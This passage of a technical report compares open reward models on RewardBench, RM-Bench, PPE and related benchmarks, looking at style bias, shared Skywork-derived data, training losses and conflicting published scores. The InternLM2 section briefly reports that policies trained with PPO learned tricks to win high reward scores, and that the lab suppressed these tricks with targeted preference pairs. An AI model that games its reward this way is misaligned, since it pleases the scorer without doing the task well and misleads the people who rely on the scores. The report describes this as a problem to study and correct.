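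| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 83.9 | 73.2 | 56.9 | 71.3 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 92.4 | 75.2 | 45.5 | 71.0 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 69.2 |
| Skywork's 27B v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 67.6 |

ArmoRM is a useful comparison because it supplied most of Skywork's labels. The two models are about equally accurate when both answers have the same style. When the styles differ, Skywork's model favors the more elaborate answer much more strongly than ArmoRM does. It scores 8.5 points higher than ArmoRM on easy comparisons but 13.7 points lower on hard ones, and that lower score drops it several places in the ranking.

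Style explains only part of the fall. About half the gap to INF-ORM comes from the hard comparisons, and another third comes from the normal ones, where style doesn't indicate which response is better. Skywork's model scores 71.9 on the normal comparisons, also behind LDL-Reward, which has the same Gemma backbone.

The errors in RM-Bench can be harder to find than those in Chat Hard, which would explain this surprising result for a model that scores 89.9 on Chat Hard. Both tests use wrong answers that look good, but a wrong answer in Chat Hard usually misses the instruction, either by being about something else or by taking the wrong form. One in RM-Bench may differ from the right answer by a single fact or line of code. When a reward model can't find the error, it chooses by style. The domain scores fit this explanation. Liu, Yao and colleagues found that the original 8B model's hard accuracy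 was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Its overall hard score implies an average of about 64% in chat and safety.

The original 8B model was nevertheless the best of nearly 40 that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested on RM-Bench, with an average of 70.1. The original 27B model is not among their top twenty. Skywork's own score for it, 68.5, would have put it fifth on that list, so either they didn't test it or it scored much lower when they did.

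A newer experiment provides an independent check on the low hard accuracy. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained Gemma 2 9B on Skywork's v0.2 data five times with different random seeds. The average scores are very close to those of Skywork's 27B model:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork's 27B v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 67.6 |
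| The 9B replication | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |

The hard score varied by only about 1.2 points (one standard deviation) from seed to seed. An unlucky training run at Skywork therefore can't explain the result, and neither can a mistake in testing the 27B model. With this data, a Gemma model a third of the size ends up with the same preference for elaborate answers. The 9B model also scored 77.4 on RewardBench 2, higher than any of the 24 models in Skywork's comparison, so the strength on one benchmark and the weakness on the other come from the same training set. (Wang and colleagues used RewardBench 2 as a validation benchmark, and some of that score could reflect tuning.)

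They then tried to remove the preference by changing only how much each training pair counts. For every pair they estimated a susceptibility,

$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi,\ \ell - L\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the loss on one part of RM-Bench, $\ell$ the loss on that training pair and $L$ the average loss over the training data. The covariance is taken over many slightly altered copies of the trained model. If the copies that do unusually well on a pair also do well on the hard comparisons, $\chi$ is negative, and giving that pair more weight should reduce the hard loss. Wang and colleagues computed weights meant to improve hard accuracy at the expense of easy accuracy, and retrained.

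Hard accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6, but easy accuracy fell from 87.6 to 73.6, and the RM-Bench average barely changed, from 66.9 to 66.4. So the Skywork data can produce a model that is less swayed by style, but that model would rank no higher on RM-Bench. A set of weights that treated each domain separately raised the average to 68.6 but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. Both sets of weights used RM-Bench as the target, so the gains there don't show that the models became better judges in general.

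The weights that Wang and colleagues computed on the 9B model also worked for Gemma 2 27B, and in part for Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that the data is one source of the bias. They note that the longer answer is chosen 56% to 63% of the time across open preference datasets, and that reward models exaggerate this tendency. Skywork included OffsetBias partly to counter it, but that dataset makes up only a tenth of the pairs.

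### Users' votes

The PPE paper provides another independent check, but only of the original versions. On the preference test, Frick and colleagues measured 62.4% for the 8B model, close to the 62.1% Skywork reports. For the 27B model, they measured 56.6%, while Skywork reports 60.3%. Both teams used the same votes, so sampling error can't explain this difference. They must have run the model differently.

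The original 27B model scored 56.6%, the lowest of all the reward models and judges that Frick and colleagues tested, and below even the baseline that favours longer answers (59.8%). The third place of v0.2 therefore depends on Skywork's own measurement, and on an improvement of either 3.3 or 7 points over v0.1. That improvement may be real, but nobody outside Skywork has confirmed it in the published PPE results.

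Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to rank the 20 language models that wrote the answers, then compared that ranking with the one from users' votes. The rank correlation for the same Skywork 27B model was 0.95, the highest of any scalar reward model they tested. Its choices between individual answers often differed from users' choices, but its overall ranking of the language models was close to theirs. However, Frick and colleagues found almost no relation between this correlation and the quality of the policies trained with the reward models.

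When users preferred the shorter answer, the original 27B and 8B models agreed with them 54.5% and 54.7% of the time, compared with 39% for Starling-RM-34B. Skywork's models therefore did not simply reward length on real conversations. Answers from two different chatbots usually differ in many ways, which gives a reward model more differences to judge by than RM-Bench's small planted errors.

In the Berkeley training trial, neither Skywork model improved the policy. Frick and colleagues had each reward model choose among 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. They then trained the language model on those choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy directly on preference pairs. Users' votes gave the resulting policies these scores:

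| Reward model used in training | Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206 to 1226 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191 to 1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181 to 1198 |
| None (the untouched Llama 3.1 8B) | 1178 | 1168 to 1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166 to 1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163 to 1182 |

In one trial, training a policy with Skywork's 27B model, then at the top of RewardBench, produced little or no improvement. OffsetBias and ArmoRM, which Skywork had drawn on for its data, both did better. The trial used only one policy and one training method, and it predates v0.2 of Skywork's model, which could do better.

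### INF-ORM and the role of size

Other developers soon built on Skywork's work. Some started from its finished reward models and others from its data. Their ranks in the 24-model comparison differ widely:

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 1 | 3 | 1 (tied) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
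| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 3 | 1 (tied) | 24 | 23 | 23 | 24 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 7 (tied) | 10 (tied) | 15 (tied) | 11 (tied) | 2 | 8 (tied) |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 10 | 6 | 18 | 13 | 6 | 7 |

INF-ORM is the clearest case of a RewardBench leader that kept its rank. It places third on RewardBench 2, only 0.2 points behind the two models tied for first. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) reports that INF trained it on a dataset derived from Skywork's. So a model trained on such data can still do well on every newer benchmark, including RM-Bench.

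Size is probably a large part of the reason. INF-ORM has 70 billion parameters, and the only other model that large in the comparison, Nvidia's Nemotron, also stays in the top four on all the newer tests. Both are built on Llama 3.1 70B, so comparing them is fairer than comparing INF-ORM with Skywork's 27B model. They score about the same on RewardBench 2 and PPE preference, but INF-ORM leads by 1.2 points on PPE correctness, 3.2 on RM-Bench and 4.4 on JudgeBench. The RM-Bench lead is the most convincing because it appears in both normal and hard comparisons. It could come from the data or from INF's modified loss. Separating the effect of the data from that of the backbone takes a controlled experiment, such as the one Ai2 ran with Skywork's data and its own Tulu data.

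INF-ORM also has the preference for style. Liu and colleagues single it out for a 36-point gap between normal and hard accuracy, but their table gives 80.0 and 54.0, a gap of 26 points, close to the 30 for Skywork's 27B model. INF-ORM stays above chance on hard mainly because it is better at judging content.

INF-ORM's lead also doesn't extend to every kind of judgment. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested five reward models on safety, moral norms and ethics, and INF-ORM didn't come first on any of them. On 1,183 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, it was right 88.3% of the time, compared with 92.2% for Skywork's 8B v0.2 model.

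### QRM, LDL and URM

QRM-Gemma-2-27B has the most extreme results of the 24 models. It's third on RewardBench, tied for first on RewardBench 2, and last or next to last on everything else. It scores 52.3% on PPE preference, hardly better than chance, while the Skywork model it was built on scores 63.6%.

QRM's method suggests no obvious reason for this. As Dorka describes it, QRM uses quantile regression to predict a distribution of scores for attributes such as helpfulness and harmlessness. To learn the tenth percentile, for example, the training loss penalizes a guess that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. A small gating network then weights the attributes and combines them into one distribution. The result preserves disagreement among annotators, and a developer can use its low end to steer a policy away from very bad answers.

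QRM-Gemma's scores may have collapsed because it learned to do well on RewardBench and little else, but its top score on RewardBench 2 is evidence against this, since most of the prompts there were new. Skywork may instead have had trouble running the model. QRM-Gemma does well only on the two benchmarks that come from Ai2, and Skywork's RewardBench 2 score for it is identical to the one Ai2 published, so Skywork probably copied it. QRM-Gemma does poorly on the other tests. On RMB, another benchmark in Skywork's table, it gets 53.4, against 69.4 for its backbone.

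A technical fault of that size is plausible. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that INF-ORM scored 39% on one set of everyday moral judgments, and 99.6% on the same set after they added an instruction to the prompt. But if Skywork's setup had broken QRM-Gemma completely, its RM-Bench score should also have been near 50, and it was 65.9, only 1.7 points below its backbone's. Dorka's method may also explain part of the low scores. Both 8B QRM models score lower on PPE preference than Skywork's 8B models, and one of them, QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2, ranks next to last. Until someone other than Skywork runs QRM-Gemma on these tests, its low ranks are weak evidence that it was fitted to RewardBench.

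LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B fell less, from second to between third and ninth. Its developers trained it with label distribution learning, which replaces a single correct label with a spread of possible ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that changing the loss did not help the Gemma 27B models, since Skywork's own v0.2 has the highest average among them across all their benchmarks. But LDL's average is only 0.2 points lower, at 71.0 against 71.2. Only QRM-Gemma is far behind, at 65.0, and its average includes all the doubtful scores.

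URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, an "uncertainty-aware" reward model designed to estimate how uncertain its scores are, ranked lower on RewardBench but did better on the other benchmarks than that rank would suggest, except on PPE. Liu, Yao and colleagues reported an RM-Bench score of 70.0, against 70.1 for Skywork's original 8B model, but its hard accuracy was higher, at 53.0 against 46.6. Further training of a Skywork model can evidently reduce its preference for style.

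### Sixteen of the top twenty

By 2025 most of the models on the RewardBench leaderboard traced back to Skywork. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. They took this as a sign that open preference data and reward models had stagnated since September 2024. That conclusion served their interests, because they were introducing a new dataset and the second generation of Skywork models, which reportedly ranks first on every benchmark. But the top six models from early 2025 clearly show the connection to Skywork, which built two of them. Dorka built on one of those two, and INF used data derived from Skywork's. Nvidia's model is also partly connected, because 7,221 of Skywork's pairs came from Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset.

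The leaderboard therefore held fewer independent successes than it seemed to. The sixteen high scores from one family mostly show that Skywork's data suits RewardBench and that other teams could reuse it. High scores from separate datasets would have been better evidence that many teams knew how to build reward models. Counting the Chinese models near the top also overstates the number of independent successes, since several of those entries repeat one company's result.

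Despite their shared ancestry, the models behaved differently on other tests. On JudgeBench, the family includes both the highest- and lowest-ranked of the 24 models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found differences in a gender bias test that uses pairs of sentences differing only in the pronoun. Skywork's 8B v0.2 model scored the male version higher in about 73% of pairs, while INF-ORM showed no clear tendency either way.

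## InternLM2-Reward: low on RewardBench 2, higher on correctness tests

The InternLM2-Reward models, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, owe nothing to Skywork. The laboratory described their training in March 2024, months before Skywork's first reward models appeared. They come in three sizes, with 1.8, 7 and 20 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues at Skywork list these scores, with ranks from the 24-model comparison in brackets:

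| Benchmark | 1.8B | 7B | 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 82.0 (22) | 87.6 (17) | 90.2 (14) |
| RewardBench 2 | 39.0 (24) | 53.4 (22) | 56.3 (21) |
| PPE preference | 57.3 (22) | 62.1 (9, tied) | 61.0 (14) |
| PPE correctness | 53.6 (24) | 60.0 (17, tied) | 63.0 (5) |
| RM-Bench | 66.2 (21, tied) | 67.1 (18, tied) | 72.1 (5) |
| JudgeBench | 59.0 (22) | 59.4 (21) | 64.3 (5) |

The 20B model drops seven places on RewardBench 2 and gains nine on each of PPE correctness, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The smaller models show no such gain. InternLM's model card gives scores on the original RewardBench that are 0.7 to 1.4 points lower than Skywork does, but the 20B model would still rank 14th with the card's score of 89.5.

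### Training on 2.4 million private pairs

The laboratory used 2.4 million preference pairs in English and Chinese, about thirty times as many as Skywork did. According to InternLM's model card, some labels came from people and some of the data came from AI models. The pairs cover conversation, articles, poetry, summaries, code, mathematics and formatted output. The laboratory has not published them, so outsiders cannot check them for overlap with a benchmark.

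With data this varied, the standards for a good answer in one field can conflict with those in another. Meta handled such conflicts in Llama 2 by training separate reward models. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao et al., 2024) describes a single reward model that receives a different system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) for each kind of data. During reinforcement learning, the laboratory adds the prompt that suits the query to the reward model's input, but not to the policy's.

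The loss is also unusual. If $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the chosen answer winning, the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log P$. Cai and colleagues multiply it by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident of the right order:

$$L_{\text{ranking}} = -\left(1 - 2\max\left(0,\ P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^{2}\log P$$

While the model has the order wrong, the factor is 1. At $P = 0.6$ it is 0.64, and at $P = 0.9$ it is 0.04, so a pair that the model already finds easy has one twenty-fifth of its usual loss. This keeps a large number of easy pairs from dominating the training. A second term penalizes scores $r$ near −5 or 5:

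$$L_{\text{penalty}} = -\left(\log(r+5) + \log(5-r)\right)$$

It has a weight of 0.02 in the total. Keeping every reward model's scores in the same range means the laboratory doesn't have to adjust its PPO settings each time it trains a new model.

Each reward model started from an InternLM2 chat model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, and was trained for one pass over the data. The laboratory then used reward models of this kind in three rounds of PPO. After each round, it looked for tricks the policy had learned for getting high scores. Cai and colleagues report that adding 20 to 100 preference pairs targeting a trick was enough to suppress it.

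InternLM left the system prompts out of its own RewardBench tests to keep the comparison fair, and Skywork presumably did the same. The models therefore lacked part of their training input in these tests, so their scores may understate how well they work inside the laboratory's own system.

### How firm the rise is

The evidence is strongest for the 20B model's rise on PPE correctness. Its score is 1.9 points above ninth place and 3.0 above the 7B model, while the standard error of a single score is at most one point. It is only 1.4 points behind INF-ORM in first place. The 20B model probably belongs in the top eight, but its exact rank of fifth is uncertain.

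JudgeBench offers much weaker evidence. The 20B model is only 2.3 points ahead of eighteenth place, so it may not have risen at all.

The 20B model's rise on RM-Bench depends on which version of Skywork's table is right. With the earlier score, it would have fallen four places instead of rising nine. Even with the current score, it is only 0.8 points ahead of eighth place.

The 7B model's low rank on RM-Bench is also uncertain, because Skywork may have copied its score from the original paper. If a new run raised that score as much as new runs raised the other models' scores, the 7B model would rank between eighth and sixteenth. On JudgeBench, it ranks 21st and trails the 20B model by 4.9 points, or about 17 pairs, a gap that is suggestive but could be chance. The gap between the two is more convincing on PPE correctness, where the 7B model ties for 17th, also its rank on RewardBench.

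The 7B model is uneven across subjects. *ReasonGRM* (2025) lists its RM-Bench accuracy as 71.4 in mathematics, against 60.6 for Skywork's original 8B model and 59.8 for Nvidia's 340B reward model. In chat it gets 61.7, about eight points below Skywork's model, and in code 49.7, no better than guessing. If the 20B model is also strongest in mathematics, it would benefit on PPE correctness and JudgeBench, which both include mathematics problems. Strength in mathematics could also mean that the InternLM2 backbone was trained on the MATH problems, which RM-Bench and PPE both use, but no published work has tested either idea.

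### Less swayed by style than larger models

On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the 20B model outscores much larger ones:

| Model | Parameters | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 20B | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 340B | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
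| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 70B | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27B | 92.4 | 75.2 | 45.5 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 7B | 85.4 | 70.7 | 45.1 |
| Skywork's 27B v0.2 | 27B | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |

The 20B model's lead of almost nine points over INF-ORM is far beyond sampling error. It stands out because style affects it so little. Its accuracy drops by 17 points from easy to hard, compared with 38 for INF-ORM and 47 for Skywork's 27B model. But when both answers have the same style, it does worse than INF-ORM, Nvidia's 70B model and LDL-Reward, so it isn't unusually good at finding mistakes.

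The private data alone can't explain this, because the 7B model was trained on the same 2.4 million pairs and falls by 40 points. The 7B figures come from the original RM-Bench tests and the 20B figures from Skywork's, so part of the contrast could come from how the two teams ran the models. The pairs that the lab added to counter its policy's reward hacking might also have helped, if some of that hacking involved padding or formatting, but this is a guess because Cai and colleagues don't list the hacks.

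Resistance to style may also lower the 20B model's agreement with users. Skywork reports hard scores above 55 for only three of the 24 models: InternLM2-20B (14th on PPE preference), OffsetBias (21st) and ArmoRM (tied for 15th). The 7B model is more influenced by style than the 20B and worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but it scores 1.1 points higher on PPE preference and 4.2 points higher on RMB, whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings.

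### The fall on RewardBench 2

The thirteen models that beat the 20B model on RewardBench also take the top thirteen places on RewardBench 2. Another seven that ranked below it on RewardBench overtake it on RewardBench 2, leaving it in 21st place. Five of those seven score between 57.4 and 59.7, close enough to its 56.3 that another sample of prompts could reorder them, so the 20B model might belong in 16th place.

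The 20B model's low score is harder to attribute to chance. ArmoRM and OffsetBias, the models just above and below it on RewardBench, score 66.5 and 64.8 on RewardBench 2. The 20B model is 8 to 10 points behind them, and each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

Malik and colleagues at Ai2 give scores by domain only for the top models, which don't include the 20B model. But Ties, the domain with several right answers per prompt, can't account for the whole gap between it and those models. Even if it got zero on Ties, its other five domains would average 67.6. The same five average 71.7 for LDL-Reward, the lowest of the 24 models on Ai2's list. With a more realistic Ties score of 54, the 20B model's other five would average only 57.

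Precise Instruction Following can't account for much of the gap to the leaders either. The leading models from the 24 score only 35 to 45 on it and guessing gives 25, so a model that guessed would trail them by at most about three points on the overall average. Most of the gap, which is 16 points or more, must therefore come from some mix of Factuality, Math, Safety, Focus and Ties.

Focus is the most likely section for a large loss. Ai2 designed it to improve on Chat Hard from the first RewardBench, and built its wrong answers in much the same way as LLMBar, the source of most Chat Hard pairs. Chat Hard is also the 20B model's weakest section on the first RewardBench. The model scores 98.6 on Chat, higher than any of the leaders, but 74.1 on Chat Hard, where Skywork's 27B v0.2 scores 89.9. Chat Hard accounts for about four fifths of the 20B model's overall deficit to Skywork's model.

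The four-way choice could widen this gap. If a model had to win three independent comparisons per prompt, the two models' Chat Hard scores would fall to 41% and 73%, and the gap would grow from 16 points to 32. But Skywork's model scores 91.7 on Focus, so either the comparisons there are easier for it than those in Chat Hard or its errors cluster on a few prompts. The same rule applies to all 24 models, so it can lower a model's rank only by magnifying a weakness the model already has. Scoring the 20B model on each wrong answer separately would show how much the rule matters, but neither Ai2 nor Skywork reports such a test.

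### Data, backbone and loss

Fitting to the original RewardBench is unlikely to explain the model's seven-place drop on RewardBench 2. Cai and colleagues described the 2.4 million training pairs in the same month that Ai2 launched the original benchmark, so the laboratory had little opportunity to tailor the data to that benchmark unless it changed the data before releasing the models.

A model trained without Skywork's data may miss gains in Focus and Safety. In Ai2's experiments, Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five backbones of 7 or 8 billion parameters, once on Skywork's pairs and once on Ai2's own Tulu pairs. Compared with the Tulu pairs, Skywork's data raised Focus by an average of 15 points and Safety by 7, but lowered Factuality by 11, for an overall gain of only 2.4 points. The lack of Skywork's data also can't explain why OffsetBias and FsfairX overtook the 20B model,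 because their developers trained them on Preference 700K and didn't use Skywork's data either.

The choice of backbone made a bigger difference in the same experiments. With identical training data, a reward model built on the plain pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, and one built on Meta's finished chat model scored 72.8. The largest change was in Ties, from 54.1 to 76.4. A reward model whose backbone had only supervised fine-tuning, like InternLM2's, scored 68.2. These results make it plausible that InternLM2's older backbone lowers its score by several points, but Ai2 did not test InternLM2.

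Some evidence weighs against that explanation. RM-Mistral-7B, whose backbone is smaller and no newer, scores 59.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the 20B model. In the laboratory's own tests, the InternLM2 chat model behind the 20B reward model scored 66.5 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, while Mistral's 7B chat model scored 59.2. A weak backbone should also have hurt the 20B model on PPE correctness, where it does well.

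InternLM2-Reward's unusual loss might lower its Ties score. Training nearly stops pushing two answers' scores apart once the model assigns about a 90% probability to one being better, which could leave the gap between right and wrong answers too small for the second Ties check. This is conjecture, and testing it would require two models that differ only in their loss.

The 20B model is weak on RewardBench 2 but not on every other broad test. On the *RoleRMBench Leaderboard*, which ranks reward models on role-play, it averages 70.6, just above one of Ai2's 70B models at 70.4. On RewardBench 2, Ai2's best reward model with that 70B backbone scores 72.2, sixteen points more than the InternLM2 model.

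Sensitivity to wording is another possible cause. *Reward Auditor* (2025) altered RM-Bench items in ten ways meant to imitate real-world conditions. In one set of items, the prompts are harmless but contain alarming words, and the right answer is to help. On these, each model's worst alteration lowered accuracy by 27 points for the 20B model, 28 for the 7B and 43 for the 1.8B, compared with 5 for Skywork's 27B v0.2. Most RewardBench 2 prompts come from real users, whose wording varies more than that of a curated test set, so a model this sensitive might do badly there. But the prompts in PPE preference also come from real users, and the 20B model keeps its 14th place on that test.

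## Qwen: its own reward models and its chat models used as judges

Alibaba's Qwen team never led RewardBench, but its reward models do better on some newer benchmarks than one would expect from their RewardBench scores. "Qwen reward model" can mean a model from the Qwen team, a model that someone else built on a Qwen backbone, or an ordinary Qwen chat model that researchers prompt to act as a judge.

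### The Qwen team's early reward models

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists scores for Qwen2.5-RM-72B, the scalar reward model that Alibaba used to train its Qwen2.5 chat models. (Alibaba doesn't appear to have released its weights.)

| Model | RewardBench | PPE preference | PPE correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 94.1 | 64.3 | 63.6 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 59.3 | 60.6 |
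| Qwen2.5-RM-72B | 91.6 | 64.8 | 69.9 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 88.3 | 66.5 | 69.1 |

Qwen's model scores 2.2 points below sixth place on the early 2025 RewardBench list. Its PPE correctness score is higher than any in the 24-model comparison, where INF-ORM leads with 64.4. Qwen's score comes from a separate set of results, but the two sets are probably comparable, since Nvidia's 70B model gets nearly the same score in both.

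The training data may explain this strength. Besides pairs labelled by people and automated systems, Alibaba included the roughly 150,000 pairs it had built for DPO. These cover mathematics, code, instruction following and logic. Each contains one answer that passed checks, such as running the code or matching a known result, and one that failed. PPE correctness tests nearly the same distinction. About two thirds of the lead over Nvidia's 70B model comes from MATH and MBPP-Plus.

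The Qwen team concluded that optimising for one benchmark may lower scores on others. Four models are little evidence for this, and the conclusion suited Qwen, whose model trailed on RewardBench but did well on other benchmarks. The team also found in repeated experiments that higher benchmark scores did not reliably lead to better policies. It published no figures for this, but the finding casts as much doubt on the value of its own good scores as on those of other teams.

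Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a reward model for training its mathematics models. The one general result for it is poor. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports its score on IF-RewardBench, which tests whether a model can rank answers by how well they follow instructions. Its rankings have a correlation of 0.05 with the correct ones, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The best scalar model in the same table reaches only 0.13, so the test is hard for models of this kind, and it doesn't measure how well they judge mathematics.

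### WorldPM: 15 million pairs from forum votes

In *WorldPM*, the Qwen team (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaced paid labelling with votes on public forums. They paired answers to the same question on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the one with more net upvotes as the chosen answer. This gave about 15 million pairs, nearly 200 times as many as Skywork used in 2024. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, then fine-tuned the larger two on ordinary preference data.

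More forum data helped most on questions with definite answers. The 72B model kept improving on mathematics, code and science questions, the 7B model improved on only a few of these tests, and the 1.5B model improved on none. All three sizes got steadily better at spotting planted errors and off-topic answers. No size kept improving on tests of people's or GPT-4's preferences, including the Chatbot Arena votes in PPE.

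Wang and colleagues suspect that WorldPM and the Chatbot Arena labels conflict over style. WorldPM relied less on length and formatting the longer it trained, while Arena voters partly reward both. After a correction for style, the 72B model beat the 7B one on those votes, but extra training data still didn't help, so style can't be the whole explanation. Some votes are also wrong. In one PPE item, a user asked whether $a+c$ must divide $b+d$ if $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$. It need not, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The user preferred a false proof that it must. WorldPM gave the false proof −1.84 and the counterexample 0.76, which PPE counts as an error.

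The scores below show how WorldPM pretraining affected the fine-tuned 72B models. Each is an average of the section scores, given first without the pretraining and then with it.

| Fine-tuning data | RewardBench | RM-Bench (altered) | PPE correctness (altered) | PPE preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 88.5 → 92.2 | 76.2 → 79.4 | 65.4 → 70.3 | 62.2 → 65.5 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 89.4 → 90.2 | 76.4 → 78.4 | 67.6 → 71.2 | 62.1 → 64.5 |
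| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 88.2 → 88.5 | 82.1 → 81.3 | 72.8 → 74.4 | 67.6 → 68.3 |

Pretraining helped most when fine-tuning data was scarce. It also raised agreement with users' votes in all three cases. More pretraining without fine-tuning had not done this, so the model had apparently learned something useful that fine-tuning could redirect. Safety results were mixed. RM-Bench's chat score fell each time, but by at most two of 129 prompts.

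Several of these scores can't be ranked as they stand. For RM-Bench, Wang and colleagues used one version of each answer instead of three styles, which removes the hard comparisons. ArmoRM scores 75.4 this way, against 69.2 in Skywork's table. For PPE, they dropped Claude 3 Haiku's answers to the MBPP-Plus programming tasks because the shorter answer was usually correct. Qwen2.5-RM-72B scores 72.8 on the altered test and 69.9 in Alibaba's earlier report.

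The main tables in *WorldPM* can also mislead, because they show scores after a correction for style. The team fitted the correction's weights for length and formatting to each test's own labels. On Chat Hard, the correction alone raises one model from 69.4 to 84.9. The HelpSteer2 version of WorldPM averages 94.5 on RewardBench with the correction, which would have ranked third in early 2025, but 92.2 without it, below all of the top six.

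The most striking case is the RLHFlow version, whose 88.5 on RewardBench would put it between 15th and 17th in the 24-model comparison. But its 68.3 on PPE preference is about four points above the best of the 24, and on PPE correctness it would still lead by several points after a deduction for the easier test. Most of that lead comes from the backbone and the fine-tuning data, because the version without WorldPM scores nearly as well. Wang and colleagues give no scores on JudgeBench or RewardBench 2.

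They also trained QwQ-32B, one of Alibaba's reasoning models, by reinforcement learning with each of two 72B reward models. The reward models were identical except that only one had WorldPM pretraining. With WorldPM, the trained model's score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests with answers graded by a language model, rose from 91.1 to 93.1. Its score on Alibaba's private coding test rose from 56.6 to 64.5.

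### RM-R1, RRM and the trouble with second-hand scores

RM-R1, from a University of Illinois group, and RRM, from a Microsoft Research group, are built on Qwen models but have no other link to the Qwen team. Both are generative judges trained to reason before choosing, using reinforcement learning that rewards verdicts that match the label.

Their scores vary widely from paper to paper. Chen and colleagues ran the 32B version of RM-R1 on JudgeBench themselves and got 56.1. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 78.8, taken from an earlier paper. RM-R1 would lead the 24-model comparison with the higher score and be close to last with the lower one.

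Different test sets can't account for this. Chen and colleagues used 620 pairs, the usual 350 with answers from GPT-4o plus 270 with answers from Claude. If RM-R1 got about 79% of the usual pairs right, it must have got only about 27% of the added ones right, hardly better than random guessing under JudgeBench's swapped-order rule. The prompt or the method of extracting the verdict probably differed too.

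RRM-32B's scores also differ between papers. Its RM-Bench score is 73.1 in one paper and 85.4 in the other, and neither team ran the test. On RewardBench 2, Chen and colleagues measured 70.1, while *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured 60.2. *Beyond Rubrics* left out Ties and set aside 100 prompts per domain, but even a perfect Ties score would raise its average only to 66.9.

Results are easier to interpret within a single protocol. Yue and colleagues gave a plain Qwen3-8B chat model the same RewardBench 2 prompts as the trained judges, and it scored 57.0. The 7B versions of RM-R1 and RRM scored between 43 and 47, so a newer backbone seems to have mattered more than specialized training as a judge. Yue and colleagues then raised Qwen3-8B's score to 70.5 without changing its weights, by adding instructions for each domain that another model had derived from the 100 reserved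 prompts and their labels. The largest gain was in Safety, from 69.6 to 93.3, which may partly reflect better judgment and partly knowledge of what RewardBench 2 counts as a proper refusal.

Training a judge on several subjects at once can lower its accuracy in one of them. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B judge from the Qwen family on mathematics, which raised its RewardBench mathematics accuracy from 86.6 to 96.4. Adding code and safety to the training reduced that to 92.6. They then trained a specialist for each subject and had one model learn from all the specialists. Its average score across eight benchmarks was about 5% higher in relative terms than with mixed training.

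### RationaleRM

RationaleRM, which often appears in tables next to RM-R1 and RRM, is the Qwen team's own model. The team built it with Fudan University and Tsinghua University, and Binghai Wang is the first author of both its paper and *WorldPM*. The stronger version is Qwen3-30B-A3B trained on HelpSteer3, in which human experts stated and explained their preferences.

The training rewards the right verdict only if the reasons are right too. A language model splits each expert's explanation into separate points, such as "the answer exceeds the 100-character limit". The judge in training lists its own reasons, most important first, and gives a verdict. Another Qwen model matches the two lists one to one. The reward is

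$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, $|H|$ is the number of human reasons, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 if not, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose the expert gave four reasons and the judge lists three, of which the first and third match. A correct verdict then earns $(1 + 2/3)/4$, or about 0.42. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the reasons.

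RationaleRM scores 87.1 on RM-Bench and 82.0 on JudgeBench. The same backbone trained with rewards for the verdict alone scores 84.9 and 75.7. The JudgeBench gain is 22 pairs out of 350, and the 14B version gained 32, so the improvement is probably not due to chance.

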